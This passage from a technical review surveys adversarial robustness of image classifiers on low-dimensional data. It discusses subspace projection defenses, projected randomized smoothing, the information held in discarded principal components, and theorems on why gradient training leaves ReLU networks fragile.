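The simplest way to use low-dimensional structure is to fit one subspace to images of all classes and replace every input with the nearest point in that subspace. This removes the part of a perturbation that is perpendicular to the subspace. The part within the subspace remains, so an attacker who knows about the defense can put the whole perturbation in the subspace. For example, projecting onto 450 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions shortens a random perturbation to about 38% of its length but does not shorten one that already lies in the subspace.

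### Early defenses

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, trained classifiers on only the first principal components of MNIST digits and of a dataset of human activities. Ordinary training doesn't encourage a network's first layer to learn such a projection, although it could. Attackers who knew about the defense needed perturbations up to five times as large, and the classifiers usually lost only 0.5 to 2 percentage points of accuracy on unaltered inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues acknowledged that the defense didn't completely solve the problem.

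Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the MNIST experiment with 26 networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. The network that kept 25 was the hardest to fool, requiring perturbations nearly three times as large as the network that kept all 784. But these were small, fully connected networks, and almost any ordinary convolutional network was more accurate and harder to fool, even without a defense. To separate the effect of projection from that of architecture, they projected the digits, turned the results back into images and trained a convolutional network on them. It was no more robust than one trained on the original digits.

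Carlini and Wagner also explained why projection had looked promising. Hendrycks and Gimpel had noticed that adversarial MNIST digits have unusual weight on the last principal components, and proposed using this to detect attacks. These components mostly describe the border pixels, which are nearly always black, so almost any change to the border stands out. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the components of adversarial and natural images.

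### Projected randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can turn the projection into a proof. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, wanted a certificate partly because a tailored attack had broken another projection defense, which kept only some of an image's cosine components. Let $U$ be a matrix whose $p$ columns are the first $p$ principal components of the training images. Their classifier works in four steps:

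1. It computes the image's coordinates in the subspace, $z=U^\top x$.
2. It makes many copies of $z$ and adds Gaussian noise to each.
3. It turns each noisy copy $z'$ back into an image, $Uz'$.
4. It classifies these images and takes a majority vote.

The vote depends on the image only through $z$. Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives a radius $R$ within which $z$ can move without changing the winner. A perturbation $\delta$ moves $z$ by $U^\top\delta$, so the prediction stays the same whenever

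$$\|U^\top\delta\|_2\le R.$$

The certified region is a ball of radius $R$ inside the subspace, extended without limit along every discarded direction. If the subspace were a floor, the region would be a vertical column. An attacker could move the input any distance up or down, but at most $R$ sideways, without leaving it.

The proof works for any subspace, including a random one. The choice of subspace affects accuracy, because the network has to recognize what remains of the image after projection. On CIFAR-10, a random subspace of 1,500 dimensions generally gave worse certificates than 450 principal components.

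To test whether the discarded directions need protection, Pfrommer and colleagues attacked a network without a projection, using only low-variance directions. For CIFAR-10, these were the directions outside the first 620 components, which hold 99% of the variance, and for SVHN, those outside the components that hold 95%. The attack did much better than random noise of the same size, so these directions are a real weakness, but it needed roughly four times the $\ell_\infty$ size of an unrestricted attack to succeed as often.

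In another CIFAR-10 test, they limited the length of the perturbation inside the subspace separately from its overall size. The table gives accuracy under attack:

| Limit inside the subspace ($\ell_2$) | Standard smoothing, size 8/255 | Standard smoothing, size 32/255 | Projected smoothing, either size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 59% | 79% |
| 0.25 | 65% | 50% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 39% | 58% |
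| 1.0 | 34% | 20% | 35% |

Larger changes outside the subspace hurt standard smoothing but had no effect on projected smoothing, as the theorem implies. The projection does not protect against changes inside the subspace, where a change of length 1 cut the accuracy of projected smoothing from 79% to 35%.

### Volume and radius

Pfrommer and colleagues compare certified regions by volume. Their own region is infinite, so they count only the part inside the cube of possible images, which they center on the origin and give sides of length 1. For $d$ pixel values and any radius $r$ up to $R$, they prove that this volume is at least

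$$v_p\,r^p\,(1-2r-2t)^{d-p},$$

where $v_p$ is the volume of a unit ball in $p$ dimensions.

The factor $v_p\,r^p$ is the volume of the ball inside the subspace. The other factor measures how much of the discarded directions fits in the cube. It relies on Vaaler's theorem that any flat slice through the center of a unit cube has a volume of at least 1. The slice through an image usually misses the center. If $t$ is the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between the slice and the center, a smaller cube with sides of $1-2t$, centered at the slice's closest point to the center, fits inside the unit cube. Shrinking its sides by another $2r$ leaves room for the ball.

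With 450 components for CIFAR-10 and 150 for SVHN, the median volumes for correctly classified images were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 volume | SVHN accuracy | SVHN volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected smoothing | 85.8% | $10^{-3175}$ | 91.4% | $10^{-1578}$ |
| Standard smoothing | 87.8% | $10^{-4377}$ | 92.6% | $10^{-4280}$ |
| ANCER (ellipsoids) | 87.4% | $10^{-3881}$ | 91.2% | $10^{-4031}$ |

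ANCER fits a separate ellipsoid to each image. The version in this comparison changes the noise from image to image, which invalidates the certificates, so its volumes are optimistic.

These large gains in volume correspond to much smaller gains in radius, because volume in 3,072 dimensions grows with the 3,072nd power of the radius. A ball with the median volume for standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 has a radius of about 0.50. A ball whose volume is 1,202 orders of magnitude larger has a radius of 1.24, or 2.5 times as much.

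The projected region isn't a ball, but the shortest distance to its boundary is still $R$, which Pfrommer and colleagues found was about the same as the radius from standard smoothing. They argue that volume is the natural measure for regions that extend further in some directions than in others. That would make sense if perturbations came from random directions, but an attacker chooses the direction. In a unit square, a strip 0.1 wide running from one side to the other has a larger area than a disc of radius 0.17, yet an attacker starting from the middle of the strip can leave it by moving only 0.05.

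The volume formula also hardly depends on $R$. The volume is largest when $r = p(1-2t)/2d$, and Pfrommer and colleagues use this value of $r$ whenever $R$ is bigger. For CIFAR-10, this $r$ can't exceed 0.073, and it is about 0.015 when $t=0.4$, which they consider a typical value of $t$. A method that could certify a radius of only 0.015 would therefore get the same score as one that certified 0.5. Volume is a fair way to show that the certificate covers large changes outside the subspace, but a poor measure of resistance to the usual $\ell_2$ attack.

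*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also adds noise in lower-dimensional spaces, but aims for an $\ell_2$ radius that holds for the full image.

### Using the subspace for a larger radius

Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, had already used almost the same classifier to increase the radius itself. Noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in $n$ dimensions has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt n$. Adding it only within an $r$-dimensional subspace reduces the length to about $\sigma\sqrt r$, so $\sigma$ can be $\sqrt{n/r}$ times as large without making the noise longer. The certified radius is proportional to $\sigma$ for a given vote, so it can grow too.

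They kept 200 components for each color channel, 600 in all, which allows $\sigma$ to increase by a factor of up to 2.3. The best results came at about half this factor, only slightly more noise than usual. At that level the network receives much cleaner images than it would without the projection. Among CIFAR-10 networks with at least 35% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 1.0, one using the projection classified about 65% of unaltered images correctly, compared with about 50% for a leading smoothing method of the time. The older method did better at very small radii because the projection reduces accuracy somewhat.

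So a subspace can improve the worst-case guarantee, though only modestly compared with the figures for volume. The improvement probably also depends on the choice of noise and training method, since Pfrommer and colleagues found no such increase in radius.

A certified $\ell_2$ radius can be converted to a certified $\ell_\infty$ radius by dividing it by the greatest $\ell_2$ length that a perturbation can have after projection onto the subspace if it changes no value by more than 1. Without the projection, this length is $\sqrt{3072}\approx55.4$. With it, the length equals the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any unit vector in the subspace, so it is smaller when the subspace contains only sparse directions.

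When perturbations are measured in pixels, this rules out most useful subspaces. Photographs usually vary most in overall brightness, and the unit vector that brightens every value equally has an $\ell_1$ norm of 55.4, the largest possible for a unit vector. Awasthi and colleagues instead measure perturbations by their cosine coefficients, which describe an image as a sum of wave patterns. Uniform brightness then needs only one coefficient per channel.

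Finding the best subspace of this kind is computationally hard. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) gave an approximate method with a guarantee, but it was too slow to use. Awasthi and colleagues therefore searched with sparse principal component analysis, which makes most of the entries in each component zero. They proved an upper bound of 30.2 on the length for the subspace they found. With this bound, the $\ell_\infty$ radius is 1.8 times as large for the same $\ell_2$ radius. But the $\ell_\infty$ radius limits changes to cosine coefficients, so it doesn't certify robustness against the usual attack, which changes each pixel value by up to 8/255.

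### Sparse components in pixel space

Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, compared sparse and ordinary principal components computed directly on pixels, using MNIST and grayscale CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and frogs. They kept 100 to 200 components and passed them to a small network. On MNIST, each sparse component used about 5% of the pixels. Under a one-step $\ell_\infty$ attack of size 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse components and fell below 80% with ordinary ones. At size 0.2, it was around 70% with sparse components and close to chance with ordinary ones.

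For a linear classifier on top of the components, the reason is easy to see. If $W$ is the projection, $u$ the classifier's weights and $m$ the margin by which the correct class wins, the exact certified radii are

$$\frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_1}\ \text{ for }\ell_\infty,\qquad \frac{m}{\|W^\top u\|_2}\ \text{ for }\ell_2.$$

The entries of $W^\top u$ are the final pixel weights. Sparse components can leave many of these weights at zero, which lowers the $\ell_1$ norm.

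Steunou and colleagues' setup doesn't support their claim that the same argument covers $\ell_2$ attacks. Ordinary principal components are orthogonal and have length 1, so $\|W^\top u\|_2$ equals $\|u\|_2$. Sparse components also have length 1 but need not be orthogonal, which can make the norm larger. Consistent with this, sparse components had a smaller advantage under $\ell_2$ attacks in their experiments. They also don't compare their networks with an undefended convolutional network, the comparison that undermined the earlier defense.

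### What the discarded components contain

Pfrommer and colleagues describe the directions they remove as features that "contribute nothing to classification accuracy." In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert tested how much a network can learn from such directions alone. They projected CIFAR-10 onto different sets of principal components, turned the results back into images, and trained an ordinary convolutional network and a 1-Lipschitz network on each set. A 1-Lipschitz network's output can't change by more than its input does. If such a network's score for the winning class exceeds every other score by more than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, no perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change the prediction. They used $\varepsilon=36/255$, or 0.14.

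| Components kept | Share of variance | Accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The components after the 512th hold 2% of the variance, yet a network given only these components classifies 85% of test images correctly. Accuracy is still 39% with only the last 1,024 components, which hold 0.02% of the variance. The first 16 components hold most of the variance, but a network given only those reaches just 43%.

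Robust classifiers can't use the components along which images vary little. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, CIFAR-10 images vary by about 2.9 along a typical one of the first 16 components and by about 0.04 along a typical one after the 512th. A perturbation of 0.14 hardly matters along the former but can completely overwrite the latter. Robust classification depends mostly on the components in between. Leaving out components 17 to 512 lowers the certified accuracy from 62% to 35%, while the ordinary network still reaches 86% without them.

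### A robust rule that is too hard to learn

Prach and Lampert also constructed an artificial dataset in which this pattern makes robust learning practically impossible. Each input has $d$ values. The first $d-1$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, so together they are the coordinates of a corner of a hypercube. A fixed rule $\phi$ assigns each corner a label of $+1$ or $-1$ with no pattern. The last value is the label multiplied by a tiny number $\delta$.

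A classifier that uses only the sign of the last value is always right, but an attacker can erase that value with a perturbation of length $\delta$. A robust classifier can instead round the first $d-1$ values to the nearest corner and look up the label in $\phi$, which works for any perturbation shorter than 1.

The trouble is that a learner has to discover $\phi$ one corner at a time. Once the attacker has erased the last value, the learner can only guess at corners that weren't in the training data. Averaged over all possible rules, its robust accuracy with $n$ training examples is at most

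$$\frac12+\frac{n}{2^d}.$$

With 50,000 examples, 23 dimensions are enough to keep this below 51%, because the examples cover only about 1% of the 4.2 million corners. Each extra dimension doubles the number of examples needed.

If $\delta$ is small, principal component analysis would rank the last value lowest, and projecting onto the top components would discard it. This would stop the attack. The remaining values would still fully determine the label, but learning to predict it from them would take an unrealistic amount of data.

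Prach and Lampert prove that exponentially many examples are also sufficient, at least for $\ell_\infty$ attacks on data for which a robust classifier exists, because a nearest-neighbor classifier works with that many examples. However, they estimate that CIFAR-10 would need at least $10^{31}$ images to bring the typical nearest neighbor within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1, based on how nearest-neighbor distances shrink as the dataset grows.

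Real classes are far more regular than a random rule, so networks learn to be somewhat robust. Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using the same total computation for each, and found that doubling the data raised certified accuracy by about five percentage points. Extra computation alone helped much less. If each further doubling added as much, going from 62% at 50,000 images to 95% would take about 100 times as many images. It would probably take more, since the gains shrink at high accuracy, as they did on MNIST. These results are for perturbations of 0.14, less than a third of the usual $\ell_2$ limit.

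The 1-Lipschitz networks seem to have enough capacity, since they could fit the CIFAR-10 training images almost perfectly, with certificates for perturbations of length 1. They did much worse on test images. Changing only the loss took one architecture from 93.2% accuracy with no certified accuracy to 76.8% accuracy with 61.7% certified accuracy.

More training images help, even generated ones. The best 1-Lipschitz model that Prach and Lampert cite reached 78.1% certified accuracy with the help of a million generated images.

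### Small residuals are not noise

The small components may mostly repeat information that is also in the large ones. This would explain why the small components give 85% accuracy even though Pfrommer and colleagues lost only two percentage points by discarding more than 2,600 of them. Prach and Lampert's table supports this explanation. Adding components 513 to 3,072 to the first 512 raises ordinary accuracy from 91% to 94% and certified accuracy from 61% to 62%. The discarded components therefore contain far more information about the class than these small gains suggest.

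*Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* tries to measure this overlap. It splits the information that two groups of components carry about the label into shared information, information found in only one group, and information that appears only when the two are combined. On CIFAR-10, it found much shared information and little that was unique to any group except the leading one. The calculation assumes that images and labels follow a joint Gaussian distribution, which the paper notes could be a poor approximation. The paper's experiments with trained networks don't need this assumption. In one, a network reached 65% accuracy on ImageNet images filtered to a band of fine detail in which people can't recognize anything.

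The small components aren't camera noise either. In M3ED, a dataset of driving and other outdoor scenes, the estimated noise was below the variance of even the smallest component. In CIFAR-10, different random samples of the images gave similar small components, which wouldn't happen if those directions were arbitrary.

Projection may remove more useful information from larger and more varied photographs. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, used TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A network trained on the leading components, which hold 90% of the variance, reached 45% accuracy, while one trained on the trailing components, which hold 20%, reached 55%. The trailing components had an advantage because there are many more of them. The result did not hold for datasets without backgrounds, where position and clutter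 matter less.

This complicates the usual model of images as points on a subspace plus a little noise. The residual after projecting CIFAR-10 images onto 512 principal components typically has a length of about 2, assuming pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, and an ordinary network can classify the images from it. For a robust classifier, the residual is effectively noise because an attacker can overwrite the useful part. Still, a small residual isn't evidence that a subspace has captured what separates the classes, even when each class has its own subspace.

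## Why ordinary training leaves networks fragile on low-dimensional data

If classes are low-dimensional and well separated, robust classifiers exist, but ordinary training usually doesn't find one. Training images that lie on a subspace give a network no information about inputs off the subspace, so its output there depends partly on its random initial weights. Even within the subspace, training tends to produce an accurate classifier that is easier to attack than necessary.

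### Weights that training never changes

Take a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU neurons,

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\max(w_i\cdot x,\,0),$$

which predicts one of two classes by the sign of $N(x)$. For a training image $x$ with label $y=\pm1$ and loss $L(yN(x))$, the gradient with respect to the weights of an active neuron is

$$L'(yN(x))\;y\,u_i\,x,$$

and for an inactive neuron it is zero. Both are multiples of $x$. If all the training images lie in a linear subspace $P$, every step of gradient descent therefore moves $w_i$ along $P$. The component of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$, written $\hat w_i$, keeps its random initial value however long training lasts.

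This component has no effect on images in $P$, so test accuracy doesn't reveal it. But if an attacker adds a perturbation $z$ perpendicular to $P$, the neuron's input changes by $\hat w_i\cdot z$.

The same argument works for deeper networks whose first layer is fully connected. It is weaker for convolutional networks because their first-layer updates are combinations of small patches, which can vary in every direction even when whole images don't. It also fails for the popular optimizer Adam, which rescales the update to each weight separately and can move the weights out of $P$.

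For a numerical example, suppose we project every CIFAR-10 image onto the 216 principal components that hold 95% of the variance, a count from Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. That leaves 2,856 empty directions. Standard initialization gives each weight a variance of 1/3072, so each $w_i$ starts with a length of about 1, and the part that training can't reach has a length of 0.96. If every $u_i$ is $\pm1/\sqrt m$ and half of the neurons are active, the steepest slope of $N$ in the empty directions is about

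$$\sqrt{\frac12\cdot\frac{2856}{3072}}\approx0.68.$$

An output of 3 corresponds to 95% confidence. Reversing it takes a perturbation of length 4.4, about a sixth of a typical image's length of 28. Random noise of the same length in the empty directions would typically change the output by only 0.06.

However, 4.4 is about nine times the usual $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. A perturbation of 0.5 would change the output by about 0.34, which is enough to change the classification only for images whose output is already close to the decision threshold.

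### The theorem for two-layer networks

Melamed and colleagues prove that this slope is almost always at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}},$$

where $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active and $\ell$ of the $d$ directions are empty. For the example, that is 0.48. They assume that the data lie exactly on a subspace and that only the first layer learns.

A steep slope doesn't prove that an attack will work, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. They therefore construct an attack explicitly. For an image with a positive output, they add up the $\hat w_i$ of all neurons with negative $u_i$ and subtract those of all neurons with positive $u_i$. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so moving in this direction raises the input to every negative neuron and doesn't raise the input to any positive one. The prediction flips within a distance of

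$$8\sqrt2\;|N(x)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active neurons that count against the predicted class.

The adversarial perturbation has the same direction for every image, apart from its sign. Its size depends on the network's output, not on the norm of the image. The gradient of the loss shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow, so training effectively stops once the smallest correct output reaches about $\log^2 d$. The output therefore stays small for at least some training images. The norm of an image grows like $\sqrt d$, so in high enough dimensions the perturbation for these images is tiny by comparison.

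CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions are too few for this, because $\log^2 d$ is 64 and $\sqrt d$ is only 55. In the example, if a quarter of the neurons are active and count against the predicted class, the theorem guarantees an attack of length 140, five times the length of the image. The theorem also requires $\ell\ge32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight neurons. Melamed and colleagues call this a limitation of their proof technique. The theorem is more useful for showing how fragility scales with dimension than for estimating it in a particular network.

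Lowering the dimension of the data subspace makes this kind of attack easier because it leaves more directions in which the data does not vary, even though it can also leave more room between the classes.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

The simplest remedy is to use smaller initial weights. If their standard deviation is $\beta$, the slope in the empty directions is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. Melamed and colleagues suggest $\beta=1/(\sqrt2\,d)$, which for CIFAR-10 is 78 times smaller than the standard value. In the example, the attacker would then need a perturbation of length 345 to change the sign of an output of 3.

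Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, has a similar effect. With step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, it multiplies the leftover components by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ over $T$ steps. If $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, training for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 reduces them to about 2% of their initial size. The reduction is smaller if the step size falls during training, as it usually does. Networks commonly trained with settings like these are still easy to attack, so leftover weights are probably not the main cause of their fragility.

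Melamed and colleagues also trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions and attacked 200 of the digits. Reducing the first layer's starting weights made the networks harder to fool when the attack could leave the subspace, but had almost no effect when the attack stayed within it.

Real photographs have low-variance directions instead of empty ones. Gradient descent does change the weights in these directions, but slowly. In a linear model with squared loss, the weights change at a rate proportional to the variance, so learning would be about 5,000 times slower for a typical CIFAR-10 component after the 512th than for a typical one among the first 16. But the low-variance components help identify the class, and ordinary networks can learn to use them. Weight decay and small starting weights reduce the random part of the weights in these directions, but not the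 part learned because it improves accuracy.

### More empty directions

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell found that high codimension hurts some classification algorithms more than others. It doesn't affect a nearest-neighbor classifier if the data lie exactly on a subspace. A perturbation $z$ perpendicular to the subspace adds the same amount, $\|z\|^2$, to the squared distance to every training image, so the nearest one stays the same.

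For the two-layer network, extra empty directions matter much more under an $\ell_\infty$ limit than under an $\ell_2$ limit. Suppose we center the pixel values so that mid-gray is zero, then add a gray border that enlarges each CIFAR-10 image to 224 by 224 pixels. Each image now has 150,528 values, but the images still lie in the same 216 dimensions. The slope in the empty directions rises only from 0.68 to 0.71, so an $\ell_2$ attack is hardly any easier. But an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can slightly change each of the 147,456 border values. This reduces the change per value needed to reverse an output of 3 from about 25/255 to 3.6/255, which is within the usual limit for ImageNet.

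Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, found experimentally that the decision boundary of a trained network stays very close to the set on which the data lie, so a small step off this set is enough to cross the boundary. The theorem by Melamed and colleagues is a version of this result for flat data.

### Accurate but fragile networks on clusters

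Training can also leave networks fragile in the directions that the data do use. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, study $k$ Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centers have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal. Each cluster belongs to one of two classes, and each training example is labeled only with its class.

They analyze two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Many different networks fit the same training data, and the "implicit bias" of a training method is its tendency to reach some of them and not others. Earlier work had shown that once gradient flow fits the data well enough, it approaches a stationary point of a specific problem: finding the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. Frei and colleagues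 prove that every such stationary point has two properties, provided that the training set covers all the clusters and each class has a fair share of them:

- it classifies new examples accurately;
- a perturbation of length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips its prediction on almost all of them.

They also construct an equally accurate network that resists perturbations of size up to $\sqrt d/8$. With many clusters, gradient flow therefore misses a much more robust solution, however many neurons the network has.

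The two radii are easiest to understand without noise and with exactly orthogonal centers $\mu_j$. Let $y_j$ be the label of cluster $j$. A linear classifier can use the score

$$\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^k y_j\,\mu_j\cdot x,$$

which is $+1$ or $-1$ at every center. But its slope is $\sqrt{k/d}$, because it adds up $k$ orthogonal directions, so a perturbation of length $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to cancel the score. The attacker removes a little of the correct class's centers and adds a little of the other class's, all at once. The robust network instead has one neuron per cluster, with weights $4\mu_j/d$ and a bias of $-2$. The bias keeps the neuron inactive except near its own cluster. Around any example only one neuron matters, and the slope is $4/\sqrt d$ regardless of the number of clusters.

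Frei and colleagues show that trained ReLU networks, though nonlinear, are sensitive to all $k$ directions in a similar way. Since the attack depends only on the centers, the same perturbation fools every network that gradient flow could reach. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' observation that adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

The theorem is about very high dimensions. Frei and colleagues allow the noise in each direction to have a standard deviation of up to 1, but with noise that large, no number of clusters satisfies their conditions at CIFAR-10's dimension, so the clusters have to be much tighter.

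### Feature averaging

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove that, with exactly orthogonal centers, small starting weights and a fixed second layer, every neuron's weights approach a multiple of an average of centers. The average is over all the positive centers for neurons that count towards the positive class, and over all the negative centers for the others. The network therefore merges each class's clusters into one direction, which leads to the same order of radius, $\sqrt{d/k}$.

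The proof requires the dimension to be at least of order $k^{10}$, or ten billion for ten clusters, ignoring constants. Li and colleagues say their conditions may not be the tightest possible. In a simulation with ten clusters, the neurons still learned averages in only 3,072 dimensions.

Labeling the clusters fixes the problem in this model. Li and colleagues trained a network to identify the cluster and then added up the probabilities of the clusters in each class. They prove that gradient descent now gives each cluster its own neurons, and that the radius rises to order $\sqrt d$. The labels alone don't guarantee this. A network that still mixes in the averages can also fit them almost perfectly, but gradient descent doesn't lead to that network.

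In experiments with ResNet-18 networks, the two-way task was to tell even digits from odd ones in MNIST, or one group of five classes from the other five in CIFAR-10. Networks trained on all ten labels withstood $\ell_2$ attacks on this task better than networks trained on only the two group labels.

But people normally train CIFAR-10 networks on all ten labels, and without a defense these networks have almost no robust accuracy. If averaging explains this, it must happen among smaller groups within a class, such as cats in different poses. The size of the effect is also a problem:

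| Orthogonal clusters | Averaging network, centers of length 1 | Averaging network, centers of length 28 | Best possible, centers of length 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 8.9 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.8 | 19.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 19.8 |

The table gives the perturbation length needed to change a prediction at a cluster center, ignoring noise. CIFAR-10's pixel space can hold at most 3,072 orthogonal clusters, and even with that many, an averaging network would withstand perturbations of up to about 0.5, the usual limit. Averaging loses much of the available robustness, but in this simple form the loss is too small to explain the attacks that work on real networks.

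### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, change the network instead of the labels. They replace the ReLU by

$$\frac{\max(w\cdot x,0)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}},$$

which they call a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU. With $p=1$ it is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, it equals the ReLU's output times $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$, so a neuron responds weakly to inputs that don't point in its own direction. A neuron aligned with the average of six orthogonal centers has a cosine of 0.41 with each of them. With $p=3$, its response to each center is only a sixth as large as with a ReLU.

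The choice of $p$ also changes what the neurons learn. When the starting weights are very small, the neurons first rotate and only later grow. During the rotation, each center from the neuron's own class that lies within 90° of it pulls it with a strength proportional to $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between them. Suppose a neuron lies between two such centers, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6:

- With $p=1$ the two pulls are equal, so the neuron rotates towards the average of the centers.
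- With $p=2$ the pulls are 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to a vector along the neuron itself, so it doesn't rotate.
- With $p=3$ the pulls are 0.64 and 0.36, so the neuron rotates towards the closer center.

For data clustered around $K$ orthogonal centers of length 1 with little noise, Min and Vidal prove that the averaging classifier fails at perturbations slightly larger than $1/\sqrt K$. A classifier with a separate pReLU neuron for each center and $p\ge2$ withstands perturbations up to almost $\sqrt2/2$, or about 0.71. In 2024 they conjectured that training leads to these two classifiers. Li and colleagues later proved, in a slightly different setting, that training a ReLU network leads to the averaging classifier.

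Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Gaussian mixture models), proved the other half for $p>2$. They also showed that no classifier can defend against perturbations of length $\sqrt2/2$, because the centers are $\sqrt2$ apart and perturbations of that length can move centers from different classes to the same midpoint. So on this kind of data, standard training without adversarial examples can find a nearly optimal robust classifier. In a simulation with 20 clusters, a pReLU network with $p=3$ came close to optimal robustness, while a two-layer ReLU network, a four-layer one, a network with tanh activations and a linear classifier all fell well short.

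The proof requires extremely small starting weights, of order $\alpha^{8K}$ for $K$ clusters of radius $\alpha$. With ten clusters and $\alpha=0.1$, that is $10^{-80}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each cluster center also needs a neuron that starts out clearly closer to it than to any other center of its class, which random initialization doesn't provide in high dimensions. In Min and Vidal's experiments, training worked from random starting weights anyway, unless they were large. They connect this failure to the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues studied.

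The 2024 paper also tested pReLU networks on real images. When the task was to separate even from odd MNIST digits, larger values of $p$ made the network more robust to $\ell_\infty$ attacks and slightly more accurate. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, and the activation also helped when the task was to recognize all ten digits, where the theory doesn't predict a benefit. At least part of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than separating known subclasses.

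### How clusters differ from class subspaces

A class made up of several tight clusters lies near the subspace spanned by their centers. If all the centers are orthogonal, so are the class subspaces, and the nearest-subspace classifier has a guaranteed radius of $\sin45°\approx0.71$ for unit-length data. This is also the best possible radius for the clusters.

Frei and colleagues' clusters occupy only a few spots in their subspace, whereas the images of a class could lie anywhere in theirs. A linear subspace also contains $-x$ whenever it contains $x$. If both occur in the data, no linear classifier can separate two class subspaces, although one can separate the clusters almost perfectly. The averaging network is nearly linear, so it wouldn't be accurate on such subspaces. Training would have to find a different network, and these theorems don't cover how robust that network would be.

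The two papers also make different assumptions about noise. In the noisiest case Frei and colleagues allow, a typical point is about as far from its center as the center is from the origin. This noise is harmless because it points in random directions, but it violates Pal and colleagues' assumption that all the data lie within a small distance of their subspace.

A pReLU network with $p=2$ could represent the nearest-subspace classifier exactly. For each vector $q$ in an orthonormal basis of a class subspace, it needs one neuron with weights $q$ and one with weights $-q$. Together they output $(q\cdot x)^2$, and summing over the basis gives the squared length of the projection of $x$ onto the subspace. Whether training would produce these weights is an open question, since the proof covers only clusters and $p>2$. Min and Vidal name unions of subspaces as a direction for future work.

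### The region where a network is confident

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) study which inputs a trained network confidently assigns to a class, rather than how it treats inputs near real images. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which the network assigns that class with probability above 0.9.

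To sample it, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the log-probability of the class. After each step they clip the pixel values to the allowed range, and they stop when the probability passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of the samples with the participation ratio and with TwoNN, the two-neighbor estimator.

Samples from a standard CIFAR-10 network with 95% accuracy and no robust accuracy had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while natural images of one class had a ratio of about 10. The TwoNN estimates of intrinsic dimension were at least 500 for the network's samples and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, samples from a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images.

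Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Both estimates were lower for more robust networks, but even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250 and a TwoNN estimate of about 150. The samples mostly looked like noise, but for a few classes of the most robust networks they resembled real animals. In one network, the classes that produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

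They conclude that a network's confident regions have far too many dimensions, so these regions fill most of the image space and come close to every image. They think robustness requires regions with about as few dimensions as the set of natural images.

Every nonempty region where a network is confident has the full dimension of the image space, 3,072 on CIFAR-10, whether or not the network is robust, so these regions can't literally be low-dimensional. A network's class probability is a continuous function of the image, so if it is above 0.9 at one image, it stays above 0.9 for all sufficiently small changes. Robustness even requires the region assigned to a class to contain whole balls around its images, and a ball has as many dimensions as the space. The TwoNN estimates are far below 3,072 because there are too few samples. They were still rising at a million samples, and Salvatore and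 colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

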